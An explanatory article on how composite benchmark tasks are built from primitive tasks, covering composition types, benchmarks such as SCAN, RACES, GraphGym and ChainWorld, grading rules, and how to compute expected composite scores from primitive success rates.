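# Composite benchmark tasks built from primitive tasks, and what their scores reveal about compositional reasoning

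## What primitive and composite tasks are, and what it means to reason compositionally

A benchmark is a set of tasks with known answers that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. Some benchmarks for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, contain composite tasks, which a designer makes by joining two or more smaller problems under a stated rule. The smaller problems are called primitive tasks. A benchmark treats each primitive task as one unit and also tests it alone, so researchers can compare a model's performance on the parts with its performance on the whole. They want to know whether the model reasons compositionally, which roughly means solving a problem by combining things it can already do.

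Counting the vowels in a word, doubling a number, and adding 7 to a number can each serve as a primitive task. A designer can combine such tasks in three ways.

In sequential composition, the output of one task is the input of the next. For example, to answer "Double the number of vowels in 'banana'", a model must count the vowels (3) and then double that number (6). Mathematicians write this as g(f(x)), where x is "banana", f counts the vowels, and g doubles the result.

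In parallel composition, no task depends on another's result. For example, "Count the vowels in 'banana', and add 7 to 5" has the answers 3 and 12. The designer may add a last step that combines the answers, such as finding their sum, 15.

In conditional composition, an earlier result determines which task to do next. For example, the answer to "If the number of vowels in 'banana' is odd, double 5; otherwise add 7 to 5" is 10, because "banana" has three vowels. A model that chose the wrong task but did it correctly would answer 12.

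Names for these forms vary between publications. In *Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?*, Xu, Shi and Liang (2024) call the parallel form composing "by parts" and the sequential form composing "by steps". In one of their by-parts tasks, the model must put words in capitals and add one to numbers, so "684 cat" becomes "685 CAT". In one of their by-steps tasks, an asterisk means that a word should be in capitals and parentheses mean that two words should be swapped, so "( * bell * ford )" becomes "FORD BELL". These two operations can be done in either order, but in the "banana" example the vowels must be counted before the count can be doubled.

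### Dependency graphs

A dependency graph shows which step needs which. It has one node for each primitive step, and an arrow wherever one step needs another's output. For the running example the three forms look like this:

```
Sequential    count vowels (3) --> double (6)

Parallel      count vowels (3) --+
                                 +--> optional last step: add up (15)
              add 7 to 5 (12) ---+

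Conditional   count vowels (3) --> odd? --yes--> double 5 (10)
                                     |
                                     +---no---> add 7 to 5 (not executed)
```

The sequential task is a path, while the parallel task has separate branches that merge if there is a last step. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines such graphs formally. Each node stands for one use of a skill. Its input is the outputs of the nodes that point to it, plus anything the task supplies at that point, such as the 5 in "add 7 to 5". The arrows never form a loop, and a single final node gives the answer. A parallel task without a joining step fits this definition if the designer adds a node that lists the results.

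The graph's shape matters because a model that writes out its solution has to put the steps in order. He and colleagues describe a written solution as an ordering of the graph's steps in which each step comes after the steps it needs. A single path allows only one such order. If there are two branches, the model can start with either, but where they merge it has to go back to a result it produced earlier. In the example above, the 3 is no longer the most recent number when the model has to add it to 12.

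A conditional task also needs an arrow that represents a decision. The graph forks after the test for oddness, and the model should execute only one branch on any given input. The steps after the test again form a path, but the model has to determine which path to follow.

### What counts as primitive

A different designer could split the vowel-counting task into smaller ones, a judgement on each of the six letters and a running tally. In the conditional example, the test for oddness could be a primitive task or part of the joining rule. He and colleagues build their composites from operations on data structures, and treat inserting a number into a search tree (a branching arrangement that keeps numbers in order) as one skill, although an insertion may take several comparisons. Whether a model "fails at four steps" therefore depends on what the designer counts as a step.

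The model may also divide the task differently from the designer. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) found signs of this in networks trained from scratch on an artificial language. Expressions in the language are instructions for editing a string of letters: *reverse* writes the string backwards, *echo* repeats its last letter, and *repeat* writes the whole string twice. One of the networks was a Transformer, the design behind most current language models. It got 92% of new expressions entirely right. When the researchers kept four pairs of functions apart during training and then tested the network on those pairs, it got 72% right. One explanation they offer is that the network learns a frequent pair such as *repeat copy* as a single operation, which works well for familiar pairs but not for new ones.

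A further test supports this reading. The researchers made the network evaluate expressions one function at a time, feeding its own answer back to it after each step, and compared the results with its answers to the whole expressions. The two agreed in only 54% of cases. Many of the mistakes came from applying functions to strings of more than five letters, the maximum length of input strings in the training data. A network might handle *reverse echo A B C D E*, for example, and fail on *reverse A B C D E E*, although the second is just the first with *echo* already applied and both have the same answer. Such a network does not seem to solve the first expression by applying *echo* and then *reverse*. Hupkes and colleagues point out that merging steps is not necessarily a fault, since a person who sees 5 + 3 − 3 does not have to do the addition. They also present their scores, obtained with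 training settings borrowed from earlier work, as an illustration of the tests and not as general claims about Transformers.

### Three claims behind one word

Calling a model "compositional" can mean at least three things: that it answers composite tasks correctly, that it correctly answers combinations of familiar primitives that were held out of its training data, or that it computes the intermediate results and uses them to reach the answer. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

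A correct answer alone shows little about how a model reached it. Doubling the number of vowels in "banana" gives 6, but so does counting its letters. The model could also have seen the combination before and memorised the result.

Held-out combinations are meant to exclude that kind of memory. The reasoning goes back to a thought experiment by the philosopher Gareth Evans, which Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) retell in *From Frege to chatGPT*. A language has ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred possible sentences. One speaker knows the twenty words and a rule for combining them. Another has a list of the hundred sentences with their meanings. The two behave identically on those sentences. To tell them apart, Evans suggests introducing a new name in one sentence and then trying it with the other predicates. Only the speaker with the rule will understand the new sentences,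 because they aren't on the other speaker's list.

Even success on new combinations does not show how a model reaches its answers. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) studied tasks of the form g(f(x)). They looked for traces of the intermediate result, f(x), in the internal activity of Llama 3 (3B), an open model with about three billion parameters. When the model gave the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite usually appeared in its internal layers before the Spanish answer. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, it was often right without any detectable trace of the director. The method can miss traces, so this does not prove that the model skipped the step, but the model seems to have handled the two tasks differently even though they have the same form.

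Researchers disagree about how much this last claim matters. Russin and colleagues hold that behaviour is enough to establish whether a network generalises compositionally, and that looking inside the network bears on the separate question of whether it has merely implemented an old-style system of symbols and rules. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) notes that evaluation still relies mainly on answers to held-out tests, and adds a measure of whether a model's internal representation of a composite can be derived from those of its parts. In practice, a benchmark designer can use scores to support the claims about answers but needs other evidence for the claim about intermediate results.

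A model can memorise primitives and still combine them, so it matters what it has memorised. Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018), in *Memorize or generalize?*, built composites whose primitives require only memory. Each primitive is a table that maps every string of three binary digits to another such string, chosen arbitrarily. The table g turns 000 into 010, and the table c turns 010 into 101, so applying g and then c to 000 gives 101. A model that has memorised both tables can look up 000 in g, get 010, and look that up in c. It has then answered the composite correctly by producing and using an intermediate result. It may still fail on held-out combinations, because it may have learned to join only these two tables. Its answer also does not show that it has a general method for either step. For example, a model that has only memorised the vowel counts of common words will not know the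 count for an invented word, even if it can double any number.

A network can instead memorise the composed table as a whole, which supports only the claim about correct answers. Liška and colleagues showed how easily a network can answer correctly without composing. They trained 50,000 small networks on eight tables and all 64 ordered pairs of them, but withheld two inputs from each pair. Most of the networks mastered the pairs on the inputs they had practised, but only about 2% got more than 80% of the withheld cases right. *Transcoding compositionally* (2019) observes that the functions in this kind of task are so simple that the main difficulty is working out that the input has parts at all. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) makes a similar distinction for today's language models, between a module that a model can reuse wherever its local conditions hold and a template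 tied to its training context.

### From systematicity to SCAN

Interest in held-out combinations is older than language models. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn criticized the neural networks of their day in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. Their argument rests on systematicity, their term for the way the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others. Someone who learned English from an enormous phrase book could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that it is raining. But any native speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn explain this by proposing that thoughts, like sentences, are made of parts that can be rearranged. The networks they knew had no such parts, so a network that handled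 one sentence would handle the other only if it happened to be trained that way.

They allowed that a network could be built to implement a system of symbols, and that such a network would have the parts. According to Russin and colleagues, the philosopher David Chalmers objected in 1993 that their argument would apply to these networks too, because it relies on features they share with all other networks.

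Three decades later, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested this argument experimentally in *Generalization without Systematicity*. They published SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands such as "jump left" or "walk twice", each paired with the sequence of actions it stands for. They trained recurrent networks, which read a command word by word, and tested them on commands missing from the training data. When a random fifth of the commands was held out, the best network got 99.8% of them right. When the training data included "jump" only on its own, but "walk", "run" and "look" in all their combinations, the best network scored 1.2% on commands such as "jump twice".

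Both figures describe performance on commands that the networks had never seen, so it matters a great deal which commands a designer holds out. When Lake and Baroni held out "turn left" in the same way as "jump", the best score was 90.3%. They attributed the difference to the networks' practice with the action of turning left, which also occurs in the answers to commands such as "walk left". Adding 32 combinations with "jump" to the training data raised the score on "jump" commands to 88.4%. The networks could evidently generalise, but they needed far more examples than a learner with a rule would. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued in response that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation.

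Hupkes and colleagues traced part of this dispute to the definition. The usual principle says that the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and on how they combine. This excludes nothing unless the parts are specified, because the whole expression can always be treated as a single part. They therefore used five separate tests: whether a network recombines known parts, handles longer expressions than it has seen, treats synonyms alike, works from the smallest parts outwards, and favours rules over exceptions. Their Transformer was 98% consistent on synonyms that occurred in similar contexts, but only 50% correct on longer expressions.

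All these networks learned one small artificial language from data that the researchers controlled. A large language model is trained on a good part of the internet, so it is much harder to tell which combinations were not in its training data. Xu and colleagues invented their own notation, which makes it very unlikely, though not impossible, that a model had seen their combinations before.

### Why designers use composites

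Composite tasks are easy to make in large numbers. Any output of one of Liška's tables is a valid input to all of them, so eight tables yield 64 chains of two steps, 512 of three and 262,144 of six. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (Xiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to 300 more varied tasks, each with code that generates inputs, computes the right answer and checks a model's reply. The paper's program can try to join two tasks when the output of one has the right type to be the input of the other. It computes the answer to the joined task by running the code for each step in turn, so nobody has to solve or mark the problems by hand.

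The designer can also adjust the difficulty by changing the number of steps, which ranges from 2 to 12 in the main sequential and parallel tasks of Xiang and colleagues. And because the primitives are also scored separately, the designer can compare the composite score with a baseline computed from their scores, in the simplest case the product of their success rates.

Xiang and colleagues also train models on their composites, using reinforcement learning on checkable answers. A program marks each answer, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the correct ones more likely. Many models also write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps before the final answer. In the sequential example, the model would write the 3 before the 6. Because a model's answers can vary between attempts, researchers sometimes report pass@K, the chance that at least one of K independent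 attempts is correct. A model that is right one time in five has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

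## How composite tasks are built and graded

Writing composite tasks by hand takes a lot of work, so several benchmarks from 2026 use a program to combine primitive tasks. The program has to choose tasks that fit together and work out the correct answer. The designer also has to make sure that a model can't reach that answer without doing the primitive tasks, which is harder to check.

### How RACES builds a chain

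Xiang and colleagues use a program called RACES (Recursive Automated Composition for Environment Scaling) to make training tasks, but a benchmark designer could make test items the same way. Each of the 300 primitive tasks, which the paper calls environments, has an input sampler, a problem text that turns an input into a question for the model, an answer function and a checker.

Some of the tasks come from a collection of programming problems, others from the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rest from human writers. To test each task, the researchers drew 20 inputs and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve each one several times. They kept the task only if more than 95% of the answers passed the checker. This filter should remove most tasks whose text doesn't match their answer function. It doesn't show that a smaller model can do the tasks, so testing a smaller model on the composites still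 requires that model's scores on the individual tasks.

RACES starts from a particular input, such as "banana", and looks for chains of tasks with matching types. The program finds every task that takes a string of letters and runs each one's answer function on "banana". Counting the vowels gives 3, so the program next looks for tasks that take a whole number, and doubling gives 6. It can branch from each new value, so the possible chains form a tree. The program explores this tree in a partly random order, shorter chains first, and limits how many extensions it makes from any one value. It also gives each task a usage budget and favours tasks with more of their budget left, so that a few versatile tasks don't appear in too many chains.

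Matching types isn't enough, because a function can accept numbers in general and still crash on a particular number. RACES therefore runs every extension and discards it if it causes an error, takes more than two seconds, needs more than 400 elementary steps or returns nothing. It also discards an extension if its output

- repeats an earlier value in the chain, or matches the output of another extension from the same point;
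- is 0, 1 or a whole number above 500;
- is more than 100 characters long;
- consists of one character repeated.

For example, subtracting 3 from the number of vowels in "banana" gives 0, so RACES would not extend the chain that way.

### Four ways to pose a problem

RACES uses four operators to turn its material into questions. Each operator determines what input the model receives, what it has to find, and how the program scores its reply.

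| Operator | The model sees | The model has to find | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEQUENTIAL | the input, and the tasks in order | the result of every step | number of correct results before the first mistake, divided by the number of steps |
| PARALLEL | several independent tasks, each with its own input | the answer to each task | share of answers that are correct |
| SORT | the input, the final output, and the tasks in shuffled order | an order that leads from the input to the output | 1 or 0 |
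| SELECT | the same as in SORT, plus some tasks that don't belong | which tasks to use, and in what order | 1 or 0 |

For example, a chain might count the vowels in "banana", double the count and add 7. In SEQUENTIAL, the model must give all three results, 3, 6 and 13. In SORT, it receives "banana", 13 and the three tasks in shuffled order. SELECT might add "subtract 2" to the shuffled tasks. The extra tasks could have run at some point in the chain, so the model can't rule them out by input type alone.

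In SORT and SELECT, the program runs the model's proposed sequence and accepts any sequence that produces the right output, even if it differs from the original. These operators test whether a model can find a plan, while SEQUENTIAL tests whether it can carry out a given plan. A model that executes chains well could still do badly at SELECT because the search is too large. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open model with four billion parameters, earned almost no reward on SELECT, so Xiang and colleagues left SELECT out of their experiments with that model.

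None of the four operators produces conditional tasks, and the paper lists conditional branching among the structures it leaves unexplored. *EnvHarness* (2026), which joins tasks for AI agents, describes one obstacle to grading them. A serial chain succeeds if every part does, and each part ends with its own verdict, but parts that branch or interleave don't produce such a set of verdicts. This is less of an obstacle for tasks like vowel counting, where a program can evaluate the condition and then run the right branch.

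### Seven patterns for graph problems

The GraphGym benchmark uses a wider range of joining rules. *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) starts from 100 seed tasks about graphs, which are networks of nodes and links, such as towns and roads. Forty are textbook problems and 60 come from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. The language model DeepSeek-V3 receives up to four seed tasks, chooses one of seven patterns for joining them, and writes the new task.

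| Pattern | How the parts join | Example | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | one result is the input of the next step | pick out part of the graph, then find a shortest path in it | 7 |
| Map-reduce | the same task on several pieces, then a summary | find the greatest distance within each separate piece, then report the largest | 9 |
| Constrained | one step limits what the next may use | find the shortest path through nodes that have enough links | 61 |
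| Hierarchical | a local property leads to a question about the whole graph | find the node with the most interlinked neighbours, then check whether it lies on a shortest path | 35 |
| Counterfactual | a change to the graph, then a new calculation | remove the links that hold pieces together, then recount the pieces | 3 |
| Logical-comparative | a logical rule or comparison applied to several results | is the graph all in one piece, and is it bipartite? | 31 |
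| Aggregate | different quantities combined into one | combine the size and the greatest distance of the largest piece into a score | 0 |

A graph is bipartite if its nodes fall into two groups with no links inside either group. The sequential, constrained, hierarchical and counterfactual examples are all sequential compositions, although a step may pass on an altered graph instead of a number. The other three patterns are parallel compositions with a final step. None is conditional. A collection can become uneven when a language model chooses the pattern. In the published counts, 61 of the 146 tasks with a pattern are constrained and none are aggregate.

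RACES computes the answer to a chain by running existing code. GraphGym can join tasks more freely, but each new task needs a new program to solve it, which the language model also writes. About 80% of these programs were correct at first. People wrote test cases to find the faulty programs, and the language model revised those programs. Of 400 candidate tasks, 202 passed all the checks, including 55 that use only one seed task.

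Wang and colleagues tested 16 models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. When the models wrote code that read the graph from a file, the average score across six model families fell from 74% on single tasks to 53% on composites of four. When they reasoned in text, the average fell from 40% to 25%. The large composites may contain harder seed tasks than the small ones, so the number of parts may not explain the whole drop.

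### Defects in composite tasks

A composite can be defective even if each of its parts is a good task. One common problem is a later step that gives the same output for most inputs. Suppose a model has to count the vowels in a word, double the count, and say whether the result is even. The answer is always yes. A less extreme example is a last step that checks whether a number is above 10. A model that mistakenly gets 12 instead of 13 will still answer correctly. The RACES filters inspect the values in one chain at a time, so they can miss a step like this. A designer can find it by running the step on many inputs and checking how often the output changes.

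*CodeWalk* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026) guards against a similar problem in one of its coding benchmarks. Each primitive task is to decide whether two short Java methods do the same thing. To make a composite, an automated builder chains the first methods of several pairs into one program and the second methods into another. If one pair differs, the two long programs should differ too, but a later method may hide the difference by turning different inputs into the same output. The builder therefore runs both programs on a set of tests and discards the composite if the results don't fit the intended answer.

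A model can sometimes skip steps. In another CodeWalk benchmark, the model must work out how a program's running time grows with the size of its input. The answer for a chain of functions is often just the answer for its slowest function, so a model could find that function and ignore the rest. Fang and colleagues check for such chains and discard them. About 83% of two-step candidates passed this check, but only 57% of three-step and 3.6% of ten-step candidates did. The few ten-step chains that remain are unusual, so they may differ from the two-step chains in more than length.

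The logical-comparative pattern can also make a step unnecessary. If a question asks whether a graph is both connected and bipartite, a model that finds the graph is not connected can answer no without checking whether it is bipartite.

A task can also have more than one valid answer. "Double the number of vowels in 'banana' plus 7" could mean 13 or 20, depending on whether the doubling comes before the addition. A graph question that expects one shortest path is ambiguous if two paths tie for shortest. Wang and colleagues had a language model rate every task from 1 to 5 for clarity, naturalness, the suitability of its graphs and the uniqueness of its answer, and dropped any task with a rating below 3. On a sample of 20 tasks, the model's ratings agreed with those of two human annotators almost as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

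Some answers are easy to guess. A SORT question with two tasks has only two possible orders, so a random guess is right at least half the time. If one task turns a word into a number and the other only takes numbers, a model can find the order without calculating anything. Yes-or-no questions are also easy to guess, which can distort a score. On CodeWalk chains of ten pairs of Java methods, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol was right 72% of the time in October 2026, but it was right on 99% of the non-equivalent composites and only 46% of the equivalent ones. Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was right on 94% of the non-equivalent composites and 51% of the equivalent ones. As the chains grew, both models increasingly answered "not equivalent" even when the programs matched. A designer can expose this bias by including equal numbers of both answers and reporting the two scores separately. Conditional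 tasks need a similar balance between their branches.

### When one task spoils another

Unlike doubling a number, a task on a real computer can damage the next step's input, because it changes the state of the machine. For example, an agent that clears the browser history can no longer look up a page the user visited yesterday.

*ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) joins tasks from OSWorld, a public benchmark in which an agent operates a desktop computer through screenshots and mouse and keyboard commands. To avoid joining tasks that would break each other, its program first lists the files and applications each task needs, what the task changes or destroys, and what its checker reads. It then scores every ordered pair of tasks. Order matters because a task that searches the history can come before one that clears it, but not after.

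The program excludes a pair if the two tasks start from different saved states of the machine, if the earlier task must come last, or if the earlier task shuts down a process that nothing restarts. Other conflicts, such as one task overwriting a file that the later task or its checker uses, only lower the pair's score. The score goes up if the tasks share an application or if one produces a file that the other needs. *CUA-Master* (2026) takes a similar approach to making training tasks for desktop agents, checking that the parts' preconditions and environment requirements are compatible before joining them.

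A chain can fail even if each pair of tasks in it is good, so Siu and colleagues also check the accumulated changes over the whole sequence. If a long chain fails, the program removes tasks from the end and tries again. Chains shortened this way make up 148 of the 347 in the final benchmark. Claude Opus 4.7 also judged whether one person could plausibly want all the tasks in a chain, and rejected 9 of 389 candidates. The finished chains contain two to four tasks and use 189 of the 361 OSWorld tasks in the pool. Destructive tasks are somewhat rarer among those 189 than among the rest, so the benchmark provides less evidence about them.

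Each chain comes in two versions. In the single-turn version, the agent gets all the instructions at once, may take 75 actions per task and can divide them as it likes. The checkers run at the end. In the multi-turn version, the agent gets one instruction at a time, with at most 75 actions for each, and the checker for each task runs as soon as its turn ends. These are the results from June 2026:

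| Model | Chains completed, single-turn | Chains completed, multi-turn | Tasks completed, single-turn | Tasks completed, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 15% | 31% | 49% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11% | 17% | 32% | 50% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 5% | 10% | 23% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 2% | 18% | 23% |

Three of the four models completed more chains when they received the tasks one at a time. Siu and colleagues attribute the difference to how the tasks are revealed and to the different action limits. The timing of the checks may also contribute, because an agent in the multi-turn version keeps its credit for a task even if it later ruins the result, while in the single-turn version the damage counts against it.

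The low scores don't seem to come from broken chains. A language model classified a sample of 320 failed runs and attributed only 3% to setup or runtime errors. In 60%, the agent produced roughly the right thing but got a value, format or other detail wrong. A more direct check is to confirm that a complete solution exists. Fang and colleagues do this in a benchmark where a model has to repair several bugs in the same program. They include a group of bugs only if every bug is present at the start and the known repairs, applied together, pass all the relevant tests. Only 25% of candidate pairs and 11% of candidate triples met these conditions.

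The ChainWorld scores also don't show how much of the difficulty comes from joining the tasks. Siu and colleagues give GPT 5.5's published OSWorld score for context, but it covers a different selection of tasks. Longer chains weren't always harder. In the single-turn version, GPT 5.5 completed 24% of two-task chains, 4% of three-task chains and 13% of four-task chains. The researchers suggest the mix of tasks may explain this. They also ran each chain only once per model and version.

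### Grading rules

The same reply can get very different scores under different grading rules. Suppose a model has to count the vowels in "banana", double the count, add 7, and double the result. The correct values are 3, 6, 13 and 26, but the model writes 3, 6, 12 and 24. It makes a mistake in step 3, then correctly doubles the wrong number. If the last step instead asks whether the number is above 10, and the model makes the same mistake, it writes 3, 6, 12 and "yes", and its final answer is right.

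| Grading rule | 3, 6, 12, 24 | 3, 6, 12, "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0 | 1 |
| Longest correct prefix | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of values that match the correct ones | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Share of steps correct given their actual input | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Grading only the final answer is simple, and it works for models that don't write out their steps. It rewards the result users normally care about. But it scores one mistake in four steps the same as a complete failure, and it gives full marks when a later step keeps the mistake from changing the answer.

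RACES scores SEQUENTIAL by the longest correct prefix, which is the run of correct values before the first mistake. The score therefore depends heavily on where that mistake occurs. In a four-step chain, a single mistake gives a score of 0 if it is in step 1 but 0.75 if it is in step 4. Steps after the first mistake don't affect the score, even if the model did them well. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defends labelling prefixes by arguing that later steps inherit an earlier error, which leaves their individual correctness ill-defined. This is persuasive for a free-form argument, where it may be unclear what would count as a good step after a false one. It is less persuasive for a chain of functions, because a program can check each step against the input it received. If an earlier mistake produced 12 and the next step is to double it, the program can still confirm that 24 is right.

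Counting the correct values in a reply gives credit for correct results after a mistake. The mistake may not change the result of a later step, as in the second reply, or a second mistake may cancel the first. The rule makes more sense for parallel tasks, where no answer depends on another.

Checking each step against its actual input separates new mistakes from the effects of earlier ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports such a measure, step accuracy, which counts an update as correct regardless of whether the model's earlier state was right. It also reports task accuracy, the share of attempts that reach a given step without any mistake. Together, these measures can distinguish a model that makes one mistake and then continues correctly from one that keeps making mistakes after its first. Step accuracy can be high even if almost every final answer is wrong. It also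 requires the model to write out intermediate values that the next function can accept, because the grader can't run a step that needs a number if the model has written a word.

A grader can score parallel tasks by averaging the parts or by requiring all of them to be correct. A model that gets four out of five parts right scores 0.8 under the first rule and 0 under the second. In the same runs of ChainWorld's single-turn version, GPT 5.5 completed 49% of the tasks but only 15% of the chains. Wang and colleagues report both exact matches and partial credit. They award partial credit by comparing lists position by position, so a model that answers 2, 3, 4 when the correct list is 1, 2, 3, 4 gets none.

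A strict grading rule can widen the gap between scores on a composite task and scores on its parts. *CDR-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-step data processing, includes tasks in which a model rates a text on several criteria. Models got every rating exactly right far less often than they got a single rating right, and scores fell more for the models that were better at single ratings. A model might give each rating as accurately as before and still score much lower on the complete set, because it has more chances to make a mistake.

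## What composite score to expect from the primitive scores

Before calling a composite score low, a researcher needs to know what the model would score if it did each step as well as it does that step alone. The usual estimate is the product baseline, which multiplies the success rates of the steps.

### Multiplying success rates

Suppose a model counts the vowels in a word correctly 90% of the time and doubles a number correctly 95% of the time. Out of 100 words, it should count the vowels correctly in about 90. It should then double about 95% of those 90 counts correctly, which leaves 85.5 right answers. The baseline for the composite is therefore 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. For a chain of n steps with success rates p₁, p₂ and so on, the formula is:

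```
expected composite score = p₁ × p₂ × ... × pₙ
```

If every step has the same success rate p, this is p multiplied by itself n times. The result falls quickly as chains get longer:

| Success rate per step | 2 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 98% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 99% | 95% |

A model that succeeds at 99% of single steps should complete about 61% of 50-step chains. To complete 90% of them, it would need a success rate of about 99.8% per step.

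*When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this into the hypothesis that an ideal reasoning model's accuracy should fall exponentially with the smallest number of elementary steps a question requires. The logarithm of accuracy, plotted against the number of steps, is then a straight line. If a model's measured curve bends below that line, its steps succeed less often in longer chains.

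Long chains also magnify small errors in the primitive scores. A model with a true success rate of 97% has about a one in five chance of getting at least 99 questions right on a 100-question test. A researcher who treated 99% as the true rate would expect the model to complete 61% of 50-step chains, when the correct expectation is 22%. The shortfall would look like a failure to combine steps, but it would come entirely from measuring the primitive on too few questions.

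The same product applies to parallel tasks if the grader requires every answer to be right. Zhang and colleagues give the example of two independent questions with success rates of 0.8 and 0.7, where a model should get both right 56% of the time. If a final step combines the answers, its success rate is multiplied in too.

Other grading rules need other baselines. If the grader averages the scores on the parts, the expected score is the average of their success rates, however many parts there are. If the grader gives credit for the longest correct prefix, as RACES does for its chains, the expected score is the average of p₁, p₁ × p₂, p₁ × p₂ × p₃ and so on. With four steps at 90% each, the expected score is 66% for all-or-nothing grading, 77% for the longest correct prefix and 90% for the average of the parts.

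### What the product assumes

The product baseline assumes that a model succeeds at each step as often inside the composite as it does when the step is given alone. This assumption can fail even for a step that doesn't depend on the others. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) joined pairs of grade-school maths questions so that the answer to the first supplied a number in the second. Several of the models tested solved the first question less often when the second followed it in the prompt. Small drops compound across steps, so if the success rate on each of four steps falls from 90% to 85%, the expected all-or-nothing score falls from 66% to 52%.

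*On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) tests this assumption. The researchers put several independent tasks from one dataset into a single prompt and grade each answer separately. For each task, they subtract the model's accuracy when the task is given alone from its accuracy when the task is part of the set. They estimate accuracy from five attempts, so accuracy on a single task can only change in steps of 20 percentage points, and averages over many tasks are more informative.

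A stand-alone test also has to use the kind of input the step receives in the composite. If a designer tests doubling on numbers below 10 but the chain produces numbers in the thousands, the primitive score will be too high. Hosseini and colleagues avoid this problem by testing each later question with the correct number already filled in.

The simplest derivation of the product also assumes that the steps succeed independently, but a weaker condition is enough when every step in the chain has to be right. The product is correct if each step succeeds as often when all the earlier steps were correct as it does alone. This is because the probability that two steps both succeed is the probability that the first succeeds times the probability that the second succeeds given that the first did. Success rates after a mistake don't matter, because the attempt has already failed.

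Mistakes may lead to more mistakes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, describe this with a simple formula in which each error raises the failure rate of later steps. With a starting failure rate of 1% and an effect of 0.02 per error, the failure rate at step 50 is about 2.6%. They offer the formula as an intuition and have not fitted it to data. If the effect is real, it lowers the average number of correct steps but doesn't change the chance of a flawless run.

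Finally, the product assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. A model may notice an error and correct it, or a later step may give the right output despite a wrong input. For two steps, the expected score is then:

```
p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × r
```

Here r is the chance that the final answer is right when the first step is wrong. If both success rates are 0.9 and r is 0.5, the expected score is 0.86, compared with a product baseline of 0.81. A model can therefore beat the baseline without any special skill at combining steps.

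Violations of the assumptions can also cancel out, so a score close to the baseline doesn't prove that the assumptions hold. If both success rates fall to 0.85 inside the composite and r is 0.5, the expected score is about 0.80, almost the same as the original 0.81.

### When some items are harder than others

So far, each primitive task has had a single success rate, but a benchmark score is an average over items of varying difficulty. Suppose a model always solves half the items in a benchmark and solves each of the others 60% of the time. Its average is 0.8, so the product baseline for a pair is 0.64. Whether that is the right figure depends on how the designer pairs the items:

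| How the designer pairs items | Success rates of the pairs | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| At random | a quarter at 1, half at 0.6, a quarter at 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Easy with easy, hard with hard | half at 1, half at 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Easy with hard | all at 0.6 | 0.60 |

The model is equally good at combining tasks in all three cases. The difference comes from the covariance between the success rates of the two parts, which measures whether they tend to be high or low together:

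```
average of (p × q) = average of p × average of q + covariance of p and q
```

The covariance is the product of the two parts' differences from the average success rate, averaged over all the pairs. In the example, every item is 0.2 above or below the average of 0.8, so the covariance is 0.04 if like is paired with like (0.2 × 0.2 or −0.2 × −0.2) and −0.04 if easy is paired with hard (0.2 × −0.2).

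The effect is much larger for long chains. If each ten-step chain contains only easy items or only hard ones, the model completes nearly all of the easy chains and hardly any of the hard ones, for an average of about 50%. The product of the averages is only 11%. A researcher who used that product as a baseline might conclude that the model was unusually good at long chains.

Such pairings can arise by accident, for example because two questions about the same obscure person are both likely to be hard. Zhang and colleagues try to make the questions in each pair independent by joining maths questions from different subjects, such as algebra and geometry. Liu and colleagues, who use the same 250 pairs, point out that choosing different subjects doesn't guarantee that the questions are independent, or that a model will answer each one correctly as often inside the composite as outside it.

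A researcher can account for uneven difficulty by multiplying the success rates of each composite's parts and then averaging the products across composites. Estimating those rates accurately takes many attempts at every part. Measuring joint stand-alone success, the share of composites for which the model got every part right in separate tests, takes fewer attempts. If the attempts at the parts are independent, this share equals the average of the products, apart from sampling error.

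### The baseline for conditional tasks

In a conditional task, a model can take the wrong branch and still give the right answer. For example, "If the number of vowels in 'banana' is odd, double 7; otherwise add 7 to 7" has the answer 14 on both branches. The expected score on items that belong to a particular branch is:

```
c × b + (1 − c) × m
```

Here c is the chance that the model evaluates the condition correctly, b is its success rate on the branch task, and m is the chance that its answer matches by coincidence after it takes the wrong branch. The baseline for the whole benchmark is the average over the branches, weighted by the number of items in each.

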